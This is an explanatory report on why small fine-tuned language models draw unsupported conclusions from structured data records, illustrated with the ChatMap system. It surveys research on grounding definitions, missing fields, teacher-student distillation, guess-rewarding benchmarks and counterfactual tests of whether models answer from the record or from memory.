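# Why small language models draw unsupported conclusions from data records, and how grounding is measured

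## What counts as a conclusion that goes beyond the data?

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Training sets its parameters, the numbers that determine those predictions. A small language model has up to about 10 billion parameters, though the cutoff varies between studies. The largest models have many times more. Small models are cheap to run, and companies use them for narrow jobs such as answering questions about a record, meaning structured data that an application places in the prompt (the text the model receives). The record may be a set of named fields with values, a table, or triples that link a subject to an object, such as "Ted, lives in, New York".

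Developers who want a small model to do this well usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of that one task. Someone then has to check its answers against the records. Human checkers are slow and expensive, so a second language model, called a judge, often scores the answers by following a set of instructions.

A record of a small city area lists 4 pharmacies, 1 restaurant, 1 school, 2 taxi ranks, 198 buildings and 1,516 metres of residential road. A user asks, "Would this area suit a university student?" A model replies, "Yes, it would suit a university student, as there is a school, a restaurant and taxis nearby." The reply is invented for illustration, but the record is simplified from one that Unlu (2023) gave to a fine-tuned model with 1 billion parameters in *Chatmap*.

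The record mentions the school, the restaurant and the taxis, but it contains nothing about students, rents or the distance to a campus. The "yes" is a hallucinated conclusion, an unsupported judgement that the model presents as if it followed from the record.

A claim is the smallest part of an answer that someone can check on its own. A claim c follows from a record R if c must be true whenever everything in R is true. Logicians write this as R ⊨ c, and in that case the record supports the claim. If R ⊨ ¬c, the record contradicts the claim. If neither holds, the claim is unsupported. *The Pitfalls of Defining Hallucination* (van Deemter, 2024) gives the example of a record of a cheap Italian restaurant. "An affordable Norwegian restaurant" contradicts that record, while "a veggie restaurant" is logically independent of it and therefore unsupported. The verdict about students is unsupported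 for the same reason.

### Grounding and factuality

An answer is grounded when the record supports every claim in it, and factual when its claims are true of the world. An answer can have either property without the other. If a university campus stands just outside the area the record describes, a reply that mentions "a university close by" is true but not grounded, because the model could not have got it from the record. If one of the four pharmacies in the record closed last month and nobody updated the data, "The area has four pharmacies" is grounded but false. Changing the model would not fix this error, because it is in the record.

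Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, write the two criteria as rules for flagging an answer:

- Faithfulness: flag the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊭ c.
- Factual correctness: flag the answer if it contains any claim c for which R ⊨ ¬c, or any claim that is specific enough to verify and is false.

In their study, R is a short reference answer to a general-knowledge question, not a data record. Only the faithfulness rule flags a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from R. Human annotators marked factual errors in 900 answers from models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and several judges marked the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, the judge agreed more with the humans when its instructions asked about factual errors instead of support.

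Researchers disagree about whether a summary makes an error when it adds something true that is not in the source. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, argued that a summary may draw on background knowledge as long as the result is true. But they found that over 90% of what summarizers of the time added from outside the document was wrong. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, had annotators sort 2,044 sentences from summaries, many of them written by newer models such as GPT-5. About 12% of the sentences were fabrications, and another 9% went beyond the document but followed from it when combined with outside knowledge. So of the sentences that added something without contradicting the source, roughly two in five were right. The two studies are only roughly comparable, because the older one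 counted phrases and the newer one counted whole sentences. Still, additions now seem to be right often enough that readers may stop checking them.

The case for the stricter rule is stronger for data records. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had models write descriptions of businesses from their data fields, among other tasks. They counted unsupported details as hallucinations even if the details might be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reasoned that models make many mistakes in detailed facts, partly because their training knowledge goes out of date. They also tagged possibly true additions separately, so that people whose applications can tolerate such additions can leave them out of the count.

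### Contradicting the input and adding to it

"Hallucination" first meant a machine translation that had nothing to do with the source sentence, according to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025). Researchers then extended the word to data-to-text generation, which *A Systematic Review of Data-to-Text NLG* (Osuji, Castro Ferreira and Davis, 2024) defines as producing comprehensible text from structured input such as tables, graphs or databases. Researchers in that field were already concerned that the human-written texts in their training data contained facts missing from the tables.

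Maynez and colleagues divided hallucinations in summaries into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the input, and an extrinsic one adds material from elsewhere. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies these terms to data and defines them more precisely. Intrinsic output contradicts the input, while extrinsic output can be neither confirmed nor refuted from it. In the survey's example, a basketball table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. A match report that gives the record as 18-4 contains an intrinsic hallucination. A report that Houston "has won two straight games" contains an extrinsic one, because the table has no information about recent form.

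The 2020 and 2022 wordings can classify the same statement about a record differently. For example, "One of the pharmacies stands next to the school" combines two real fields from the city record into a claim about location. This is intrinsic under the 2020 wording, because every part of it comes from the input, but extrinsic under the 2022 wording, because the record cannot confirm the location.

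Extrinsic hallucinations also differ in whether they can be checked. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction* (2024) gives the example of a model that receives a single triple, saying that Ted lives in New York, and writes that Ted lives in a city of 8.4 million inhabitants. Anyone can look up the population. "This area suits a university student" is also an extrinsic hallucination, but no reference work would confirm or refute it.

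Some recent definitions would not count the student verdict as a hallucination. Liu and colleagues want every evaluation to specify the reference world against which it checks claims, the part of that world the model can see, and a rule for conflicts between sources. Each claim is then true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes the answer a hallucination. If the city record is the reference world, the verdict about students is unknown. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, instead define a hallucination as a wrong answer that the model gives without expressing doubt. Only 35% of the papers they audited define it as a confident or plausible error. Their own tests use questions with known correct answers, but the point about doubt also applies to records. A model that replied "the record has nothing on universities or rents, so I cannot tell"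 would be abstaining rather than drawing an unsupported conclusion.

### From restating a field to passing judgement

Answers range from copying a number to inventing a verdict. The table places four statements about the city area on this range and gives each the nearest label from Ding and colleagues' scale for summaries.

| Kind of statement | Example | What it needs | Nearest label |
|---|---|---|---|
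| Restating a field | "There are four pharmacies." | One field | Explicitly supported |
| Computing from fields | "There are four times as many pharmacies as restaurants." | Two fields and arithmetic | Implicitly supported |
| Defensible inference | "People probably live here." | Fields, plus common knowledge of what residential roads are for | Out-dependent |
| Unsupported judgement | "The area suits a university student." | Facts about the area that no field contains, and a standard of what suits | Fabricated |

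The boundary between the last two rows is hard to draw because both need something from outside the record. One relies on the general knowledge that residential roads serve homes, which holds in any city. The other relies on a local fact, that rents in this particular area are low, and a model given only the record has no source for it. An answer that relies on general knowledge can be defensible if it keeps the "probably", but one that relies on a local fact missing from the record is a guess.

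Evaluative questions lead models to conclusions that go beyond the data. Deciding whether an area "suits" a student requires a standard (such as being cheap, quiet or close to lectures), a way to weigh the criteria, and local facts to judge them by. The user in the example has supplied no standard, and the record has few of the facts. "Is it safe?" needs crime or accident figures, and "Would a café be profitable here?" needs rents, footfall and prices. Each question is phrased as a request for a verdict, so a fluent "yes" that cites two or three real fields looks like an answer even when the record doesn't support it.

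*PhantomFill* (2026) reports a case much like the city record, in which the record counts things and the question is about their quality. The record lists 12,400 likes and 870 replies for a social media post but doesn't include the text of any reply, and the question is how the audience felt. When no instruction forbade it, models writing free prose made up a sentiment in 39% of cases.

People also disagree about which conclusions go beyond the data. Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, relays an example from tourism, where the question is whether a text hallucinates if it describes an attraction 10 km away as "close". Van Deemter asks whether "It's a warm day" follows from a temperature above 22 degrees. In a pilot study of advertisements, van Deemter's team told annotators to accept "This place has an amazing atmosphere" because nobody could easily prove it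 false in court. That rule tests truth, or at least legal risk, rather than grounding. Automatic checks also differ on similar cases. When Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, compared two of them on restaurant records, one accepted "a moderate restaurant" as expressing a moderate price range and the other reported the price as missing.

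Ding and colleagues trace much of the human disagreement to guidelines that never specify how much outside knowledge an annotator may use. In one of their examples, the document mentions that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won a green jacket, and the summary says he won the Masters Tournament. A golf fan would read this as a paraphrase, but someone who doesn't know that Masters winners receive a green jacket would read it as an invention. Niu and colleagues gave each response to two annotators, who agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of the exact passages at fault. One of the study's categories covers "inferred details, insights, or sentiments", which would include a judgment about what suits students. Even careful annotators will therefore disagree about some evaluative answers, but one school and one restaurant clearly don't support the claim "suits a university student".

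### What a missing field means

The city record has no entry for universities. Somebody may have checked and found none, so the true value is zero. A university may exist that nobody recorded, or the record may never have been designed to include universities. What a model can justifiably conclude depends on which of these is true.

| Why there is no entry | "There is a university in the area" | "There is no university in the area" |
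|---|---|---|
| Zero | Contradicted | Supported |
| Possibly not recorded | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Not asked | Unsupported | Unsupported |

The lower two rows have the same labels but differ as evidence. A university is large and well known, so mappers who entered four pharmacies and two taxi ranks would probably have entered one too. Its absence from their map makes a university less likely but doesn't rule one out. If nobody asked for universities, the absence isn't evidence either way.

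Database researchers distinguish the closed-world assumption, under which anything a database does not state is false, from the open-world assumption, under which it is unknown. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) gives the example of a collection with 500 songs by Bob Dylan. Under the open-world assumption, a query asking whether Dylan wrote the anthem of Vanuatu must still return "maybe". *Negative Statements Considered Useful* (2020) treats both assumptions as extremes and describes a compromise that applies the closed-world assumption to some fields and the open-world assumption to the rest.

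In the published city records, a missing entry means different things for different kinds of data. Unlu built the records from OpenStreetMap, a map that volunteers maintain, and listed only the types of amenity present within a 300-metre radius. Some records include "1 university(s)", so a reader can take a missing university entry to mean that the map shows none there, though the map itself may have gaps. For land use, Unlu dropped any type that covered 2% of the circle or less, so a park of about 5,600 square metres could lie inside the circle without appearing in the record. Residential land use is missing from every record because the volunteers had seldom tagged it.

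The published prompt gives the radius but none of these rules, so a model has to guess which one applies. *ClosureBench* (Belardinelli, Corradini and Leonesi, 2026) includes the rule in the prompt. Its test items come in versions with the same facts but different rules for treating unstated facts. In the open-world version of its worked example, the correct answer is "unknown".

Treating a null, an explicit marker for an empty field, as false also goes beyond the data. *ExtractBench* (2026), a test of turning documents into structured data, distinguishes a null from both a filled field and an absent one. In the business records of Niu and colleagues, some models (all from 2023) treated null as false, which would turn a restaurant with an empty WiFi field into one without WiFi. The annotators marked such statements as hallucinations because the data normally expressed a negative with an explicit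 "False" or "No".

People read gaps this way too, often with good reason. Van Deemter observes that if a weather forecast does not mention a hurricane, listeners will infer that none is coming. The inference works because a forecaster would have mentioned one. A reader of the city record may conclude that there is no university within the circle if they know that the record's builder looked for universities and that the map is complete. Otherwise, they may conclude only that the record lists none. In either case, the reader cannot judge whether the area suits a student, because a campus 400 metres from the centre would fall outside the circle and the rents are unknown.

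## Why does fine-tuning teach a small model to answer beyond its record?

The record in the student example comes from ChatMap, a system Unlu built in 2023 for answering questions about any small area of Istanbul. Unlu published the instructions used to create the training data, along with seven of the model's answers and the records they were based on, so readers can compare the answers with those instructions and records.

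The small model in ChatMap is Falcon 1B, which had not been trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning it required thousands of questions with answers, so Unlu had GPT-3.5, a much larger model from OpenAI, write them. Researchers call the larger model the teacher and the small model that trains on its answers the student. Unlu gave the teacher one area record at a time and asked for 50 question-answer pairs on very diverse topics. This produced 4,111 pairs from 81 records.

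Unlu gave the teacher, GPT-3.5, instructions that are hard to follow together. It was told to leave out any question that the record could not answer, and not to write replies saying that the information was insufficient. One version of the prompt repeats the warning several times and asks the teacher to say it back before starting. The same prompt asks for creative questions, such as which business would suit the area, or whether a grocery shop there would earn much. A list of amenities and road lengths is not enough to determine what a shop would earn. A teacher that tries to follow both instructions is likely to ask the question anyway and answer it as if the record were sufficient. Unlu published only one of the 4,111 question-answer pairs, so how often GPT-3.5 did this is unknown. The published pair is harmless, with a question about what an area with a gallery offers culture lovers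 and the answer that they can explore the gallery.

Unlu fine-tuned Falcon with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA keeps an original matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. Training changes only A and B. Unlu set r to 16. For a matrix with 2,048 rows and columns, this reduces the number of trained values from 4.2 million to about 65,500, so a single moderate graphics processor was enough. Keeping W₀ fixed also helps the model retain what it learned before, but it does not protect the model from bad examples, because the model still uses W₀ and the trained matrices together to compute every answer.

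### What ChatMap answered

In one published exchange, a father of two children aged 4 and 6 asks why he would consider moving to an area in the district of Beyoğlu. The model answers that the area could suit a family because it has "a family-friendly environment and a variety of amenities". The record does include a variety of amenities, including 8 pharmacies, 4 places of worship, 3 banks, 2 public baths and a library. But it lists no school, kindergarten or park, and nothing else in it shows that the area is family-friendly.

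A lawyer asks whether to open an office in a part of Şişli. The model's answer is that a bank and a hospital suggest a need for legal services, so an office may be a good option. The record lists a bank and two hospitals, but it has no figures on rents, demand or how many lawyers already work there. The answer reads like an argument because its premises are true, but they do not support its conclusion.

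ChatMap's actual reply to the student question was better than the invented one at the start of this report. Asked whether the area would be convenient for a university student, ChatMap began by saying that "the presence of a university would be convenient for university students". The record lists no university, and the sentence could mean either that there is one or that one would be nice to have. The model then correctly said that the data had no specific information about the student population. This partial abstention is a little surprising, because Unlu had forbidden the teacher to write such replies. Some may have ended up in the training set anyway (the repeated warnings suggest that GPT-3.5 was prone to writing them), or Falcon may have learned the phrasing before fine-tuning.

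Of the other four answers, one calls an area residential, which is a defensible inference from its roads and schools. The remaining three name a couple of amenities and then judge the area. One says that cafés, restaurants and a post office make an area enjoyable for tourists, but doesn't mention the arts centre in the same record. Including its answers to the father and the lawyer, ChatMap gave five verdicts, all favourable, although only the tourist's and the lawyer's questions could have been answered no. The author selected these seven answers, so they illustrate how the model goes beyond its records but can't show how often it does.

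Unlu's only measurements were the training loss and the validation loss. For a teacher's answer of T words, y₁ to y_T, the loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(yₜ | record, question, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The training loss is low when the student gives a high probability to each word the teacher wrote. The validation loss is the same quantity measured on the 1% of pairs, about 41, that Unlu kept out of training. Neither loss compares the answer with the record. If the teacher wrote that a grocery shop would do well, a student that predicts those words gets a lower loss than one that leans towards "the record does not say". This is also true of the validation loss, because the same teacher wrote the validation answers.

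Unlu also did not ask Falcon the seven questions before fine-tuning, so ChatMap illustrates a model answering beyond its record but cannot establish that fine-tuning caused this. Evidence of the cause has to come from studies that varied the training and observed how the answers changed.

### Training texts that go beyond their records

A small model that learns to imitate its training texts will also imitate any claims they add beyond the record. The clearest tests of this come from data-to-text research in 2019 and 2020, which used now-obsolete networks trained on a single dataset, without the broad pretraining that every current language model gets.

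Many of these tests used WikiBio, a dataset that pairs the infobox of a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. According to *Sticking to the Facts* (2019), it has 728,321 pairs, with about 12 filled fields per infobox. The infobox and sentence are paired because they appear on the same page, and nobody wrote the sentence from the infobox. In *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (2019), Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues found that 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the infobox. For instance, Michael Dahlquist's infobox gives his dates, birthplace, occupation and instrument, while the sentence adds that he drummed in the band Silkworm.

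No model could infer "Silkworm" from that infobox. But a model can learn that sentences about drummers name a band, and it may then name one for the next drummer even if the record doesn't.

Filippova (2020), in *Controlled Hallucinations*, tested how much such noisy pairs matter by leaving them in the training set but telling the model which ones they were. One way of finding them was to count the words in each text that do not appear in the record. The other was to compare two networks, only one of which received the record. If the network without the record predicted a word better, the record probably did not explain that word. Filippova sorted the pairs into five groups by how much unexplained text they contained and put a tag for the group in front of each record. When the trained model wrote about new records, it always received the tag for the cleanest group.

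Human raters judged 51% of the sentences faithful when the network had trained without tags, 76% with tags from the word-count method, and 66% with tags from the two-network method. The sentences covered about as many fields with tags as without. Since the network design and training pairs were the same throughout, much of the unsupported text must have come from imitating the noisy pairs. The raters accepted some everyday background knowledge, so their standard was looser than strict grounding.

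Removing the noisy pairs worked much less well. Filippova also trained a network on only the cleanest fifth of the data. On an automatic score, the network's precision rose only from 75.9 to 76.3, while its recall fell from 42.0 to 37.7. This is a poor test of cleaning, though, because the network also had four-fifths fewer examples to learn from.

The E2E dataset contains short restaurant descriptions that crowd workers wrote from records of up to eight fields, and as many as 40% of them leave something out or add something. In one, the worker wrote that a coffee shop was in the city centre, although it was listed in the record as by the river. In *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019) corrected the records to match the texts and retrained their systems. In the best case, errors fell by 97%, from 4.27 to 0.12 per 100 fields.

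However, almost all of those errors were omissions. Before the correction, the system left out 4.11 fields in every 100 and added only 0.14. When the team corrected only the additions in the training data, the error rate fell to 3.09, and when they corrected only the omissions, it fell to 0.53. Noisy texts clearly damaged the output, but in this case mostly by teaching the model to leave fields out. Perhaps a model learns to add facts only when the additions in its training data follow a pattern. Biographies routinely mention a nationality or a band whether or not the infobox does, while a crowd worker's mistake about a coffee shop is a one-off. Dušek and colleagues did not test this explanation.

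Human writers add judgements as well as facts. *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* (2024) attributes the mismatch between record and text partly to annotators who bring in their own background knowledge, and partly to datasets that take record and text from separate sources. In its example, the text for a Wikipedia table contains the phrase "fun game", though nothing in the table shows that the game was fun. A teacher model does the same when it calls an area good for tourists, and its student learns from that text as it would from human-written text.

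### Training sets in which every question has an answer

ChatMap's training set was meant to contain no unanswerable questions, which are questions that the supplied record does not settle. A student model trained on such a set sees only questions followed by answers, so it has no examples from which to learn when to decline.

The closest recent test, Li and Liu's *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026), used supplied text instead of records. Li and Liu fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model that already followed instructions, with a memory-saving form of LoRA. One version trained on about 1,000 examples of financial writing. Another trained on those plus about 2,500 more, mostly calculation exercises, which did not show when a number would be out of place. Li and Liu then had each model summarise 240 financial texts and counted the summaries that contained an invented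 sum of money.

| Model | All texts | Texts with no absolute amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 5.4% | 0.8% |
| After financial writing | 82.5% | 90–100% |
| After financial writing, finance questions and calculation | 90.8% | 90–100% |

The second column is relevant to data records. Its texts gave no sums of money, though some gave percentages. The model almost never made up a sum before fine-tuning, but nearly always did afterwards. Stock phrases like "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in more than a third of the outputs, in summaries of unrelated texts. Fine-tuning had this effect even though the LoRA method left the original weights unchanged.

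Li and Liu argue that the kind of training data matters more than the amount. They trained another version on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone, and it invented sums in 64.6% of summaries, 26 points fewer than the version with calculation exercises. That gap is probably too large because, as Li and Liu point out, the comparison model often got stuck repeating one sentence, which left it less room to invent anything. Even without the comparison, the jump from 5.4% to 82.5% needs explaining, and calculation exercises had no part in it.

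The experiment shows that fine-tuning can make a model stop declining questions that the source text doesn't answer, even when that text is in the prompt. Li and Liu did not train a version with unanswerable examples, so the experiment can't establish that their absence was the cause.

A much smaller test did include refusals in the training data. A developer who published a 125-million-parameter model on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, compared its answers before and after fine-tuning on 7,141 pairs, 714 of which matched a question with a refusal. This is one developer's test, scored by a judge, and its prompts contained no record, so the model had to answer from what it had learned in training.

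| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Invented specifics, 327 answerable questions | 1.5% | 48.6% |
| Fully correct, same questions | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Refused, same questions | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Refused, 30 questions with no definite answer | 0.0% | 80.0% |

The model rarely invented facts before fine-tuning because its output was mostly incoherent and seldom specific enough to contain an invention. Fine-tuning taught it what a factual answer sounds like. The fine-tuned model gave "approximately 90%" as the share of its products a company had bought directly from manufacturers, when the correct figure was 72%.

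The refusals worked only for the kind of question they covered. All 714 were responses to visibly incomplete questions, such as "What did the Court hold?" with no case named. The question about the company was complete, but the model lacked the fact needed to answer it. "Would this area suit a student?" is also complete, so a ChatMap student model trained this way might have learned to ask for clarification when a question is vague and still have answered this one.

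### A teacher that knows more than its student

Another explanation is that the student may learn to guess from the teacher's correct answers. If the teacher knows who founded a company and the student does not, training on the teacher's answer is meant to teach the student that fact, but it may instead teach the student to name a founder even when it doesn't know who the founder is. The main experiments on this date from 2024 and used questions that models answered from memory, so applying their results to records is an extrapolation.

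Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, worked out what a model should learn from a question it has no knowledge about. It cannot connect the question to the answer, but it can still lower its loss by learning which answers such questions tend to get. Across all the unfamiliar examples, the best it can do is a single blind guess:

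P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, sᵢ)

Here sᵢ is the training answer to the i-th unfamiliar question, and P is a distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. For ordinary fine-tuning, the best P assigns each answer a probability equal to its frequency among the unfamiliar examples.

They tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the correct letters for the unfamiliar questions were evenly spread over A to D. In another, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions drifted towards an even spread and the second model's towards B and C, whatever the right answer was. On trivia questions, a model trained on ordinary answers to unfamiliar questions gave more wrong answers as the test questions got harder for it. A model trained to answer unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" gave that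 response instead. A third model was trained with just as many "I don't know" labels, but on randomly chosen questions. It abstained about equally often whether or not it could answer correctly.

If the same thing happens with records, the student's blind guess would take the typical form of the teacher's verdicts. For a set like ChatMap's, that might be "name two or three amenities, then say something favourable", and its published answers fit this pattern. One could test this by asking the same question about different records and checking whether the verdict changes, but the seven published answers don't allow that because each answers a different question.

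Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested the teacher-student gap directly. They put trivia questions to two LLaMA models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 13 billion. If a model answered correctly, they kept its answer as a training example, and otherwise they replaced it with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7B model on its own set or on the larger model's set, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. These are the averages over five training lengths:

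| Source of training answers | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 7B model itself | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 |
| The 13B model | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 |

Training on the larger model's answers roughly doubled the number of wrong answers. Wee and Baghdadi report an average increase of 125% because they average the percentage changes for each training length. The number of correct answers rose by almost the same amount, as the student attempted about 1,570 more questions and got half of them right. When it trained on its own answers, about nine in ten of its attempts were right.

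Wee and Baghdadi partly acknowledge a weakness in this comparison. The 13B model had learned more facts, so its set contained fewer "I don't know" labels. The student may have guessed more because it was trained on fewer abstentions, not because it lacked particular facts. Kang and colleagues' third model shows that the placement of these labels matters as well as their number, since a model trained with them on the wrong questions abstains at the wrong times.

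How long the training lasts also matters. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, first asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, each question many times. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right. Then they fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and while it had not yet learned them they did almost no harm. The damage came later, as it memorised them. A simple regression describes the pattern well:

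accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of the set that is known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that is unknown and learned)

The worst case was a model fine-tuned only on facts that were new to it. When training stopped early, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model correctly answered 95.6% of the questions that were easiest for the original model. After 50 passes, it correctly answered 55.8% of them. It could still answer questions, but it had become worse at using facts it had learned before fine-tuning.

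ChatMap trained Falcon for about two passes over the data. If Falcon behaves at all like PaLM, it would have memorised few new facts in that time, so this mechanism would have had little effect. A model probably learns a style of answering much faster than it learns new facts, particularly when each record comes with some 50 answers in the same voice.

Later work has extended these findings, but not to data records. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) notes that the earlier studies dealt mostly with questions answered from memory. It also cites evidence that after a model learns new facts, the words in the answers it learned become more likely even in unrelated contexts. The stock sums of money in Li and Liu's summaries look like an example of this.

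A weaker teacher is not necessarily safer. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) compared students of 14-billion- and 72-billion-parameter teachers on reasoning tasks. Where the larger teacher was much better at a task, its benefits generally outweighed any harm from the capacity gap between teacher and student. However, the study did not count unsupported claims, and a student could get better at reasoning while getting worse at abstaining.

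When the prompt includes a record, the teacher's extra knowledge could do harm in a way that none of these experiments tested. ChatMap's records name the district. GPT-3.5's training data very likely included a lot of text about Fatih, which has many of Istanbul's famous monuments, and that may be partly why it called an area there attractive to tourists. The training pair would then contain the amenity counts and the verdict, but not the knowledge that connected them. A student model with less of that knowledge might learn to treat cafés and post offices as the reason an area attracts tourists.

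### Marking that rewards a guess

Both training examples and tests shape a model, because developers use test scores to choose between models and tune them. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual scoring makes guessing the best policy.

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model is 40% confident in an answer, giving it has an expected score of 0.4 points, while abstaining scores 0. Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining at any confidence above zero.

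Kalai and colleagues propose that a test should announce a confidence threshold t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. With confidence p, the expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, an error costs 3 points (the paper's text says 2, but its formula gives 3). The guess at 40% confidence now earns 0.4 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4, and abstaining still earns 0. Of ten widely used benchmarks that the team examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining.

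An earlier experiment by Kang and colleagues supports this argument about incentives. They trained Llama 2 7B by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that score well. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. In one version, abstaining also lost 3 points, so a guess could never score worse than abstaining. In the other, abstaining scored 0, so a guess had a better expected score only when the model was more than 60% confident. On unfamiliar questions, the first model guessed and the second abstained. Here again, the model answered the questions from memory.

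Kalai and colleagues say that the argument also holds for systems that search for documents and put them in the prompt, because a guess can still score points when the search doesn't settle the question. But the argument assumes that abstaining always scores zero, which need not be true of tests on records. If a test includes unanswerable questions and marks "the record does not say" as the correct answer to them, right-or-wrong marking rewards abstaining on those questions. The problem arises when a test has no such questions, and ChatMap's training set has none either.

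For an evaluative question, the record makes neither "yes" nor "no" correct, so the relevant confidence is the probability that the grader will accept the answer. Several of the ten benchmarks use a judge, and Kalai and colleagues warn that it may sometimes accept a bluff. A plausible-sounding detail such as "with cafés, restaurants and a library" could make a judge very likely to accept an unsupported verdict.

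Their paper also gives one reason models make errors before any fine-tuning. Some facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A record in the prompt supplies some facts, but the model still relies on memory for anything the record leaves out, such as rents in Maltepe.

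ChatMap's fine-tuning used no test scores or rewards, so this cause could have reached Falcon only through its teacher. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) reports that teachers can become overconfident when reinforcement learning rewards them for answers that a program can check, and that their students inherit both the overconfidence and the inability to recognise uncertainty. The effect was most common on questions that depend on knowledge.

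### Preference training and supplied documents

Many small models that developers fine-tune today have already gone through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied how this training affects models' performance on tasks with a document in the prompt. They wrote 940 pairs of documents that were identical except for the central claim, which agreed with what models generally treat as true in one version and conflicted with it in the other. The models had to summarise the document, so in both cases the right response was to report the claim as written.

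The gap is the difference between the shares of faithful summaries in the two versions. In Tulu 3 8B, it was 6.3 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning on examples and 26.1 after preference training. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 5.0 to 11.3. Similar gaps appeared when the models had to answer in one sentence, decide whether the document implied a statement, or copy out the document's conclusion. When the team rebuilt the preference pairs so that the faithful summary was the preferred one and repeated preference training, the gap in their own model fell from 21.6 to 10.7 points. So the choice of preferred answers was at least partly responsible for the gap.

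As Zahraei and colleagues note, this failure differs from ChatMap's. Their models changed or suppressed a claim in the document, while a hallucinated conclusion adds a claim that the record does not contain. The gap was also close to zero on subjective topics, where a model had no firm prior belief, and whether an area suits students seems to be such a topic. The more limited lesson for ChatMap is that training meant to make a model more helpful and less harmful can also make it less faithful to the text it is given.

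### Which causes could explain ChatMap

| Cause | What the evidence used | Place in ChatMap's fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Training texts that go beyond the record | Data records: Fillippova on biographies, Dušek and colleagues on restaurants (mostly omissions) | Likely, but nobody has counted the cases |
| No unanswerable questions in training | Supplied prose: Li and Liu, without isolating this cause. Memory: the 125-million-parameter model | Present by design, effect unmeasured |
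| A teacher that knows more than the student | Memory: Kang, Wee, Gekhman and their colleagues | Possible |
| Marking that rewards guessing | A theoretical argument. Memory: Kang and colleagues | None directly, perhaps through GPT-3.5 |
| Preference training | Supplied documents: Zahraei and colleagues, on a different failure | None directly, perhaps through GPT-3.5 |

Only the first cause has been tested directly on data records, and that test used small networks from 2020. It is also the simplest explanation for ChatMap, because if the teacher wrote favourable verdicts that the records did not support, fine-tuning trained the student to reproduce them. The first two causes probably worked together, since a teacher that is not allowed to say data are missing can write little except an unsupported verdict when the question asks for a judgement.

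A small experiment could separate these causes. It would fine-tune a current 1-billion-parameter model on the same 81 records three times: with the teacher's pairs as they are, with the unsupported verdicts removed, and with unanswerable questions and abstentions added. Counting the unsupported claims made by each version and by the original model would show how much each cause contributes.

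## Does the model answer from the record or from memory?

When a model answers a question about a record, it can draw on the text in the prompt and on its memory, which is whatever it learned in training and holds in its parameters.

A correct answer doesn't show whether the model used the record or its memory. If a table lists Madrid as the capital of Spain, a model that reads the cell and one that answers from memory will both answer "Madrid" when asked for the capital. The difference matters when a record is newer than the training data or describes something private or hypothetical.

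Researchers can use a counterfactual record to test whether a model answers from the record or from memory. They change some values to contradict well-known facts, keep the structure and the question the same, and compare the model's accuracy on the original and changed versions. For example, if the changed record lists Lisbon as Spain's capital, the correct answer is "Lisbon", and a model that answers "Madrid" is almost certainly relying on memory.

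A little algebra shows what the comparison measures. Let g be the share of questions that the model answers correctly from the record. Suppose it answers the rest from memory, which supplies the true answer a share m of the time. Then

original accuracy = g + (1 − g) × m

counterfactual accuracy = g

gap = (1 − g) × m

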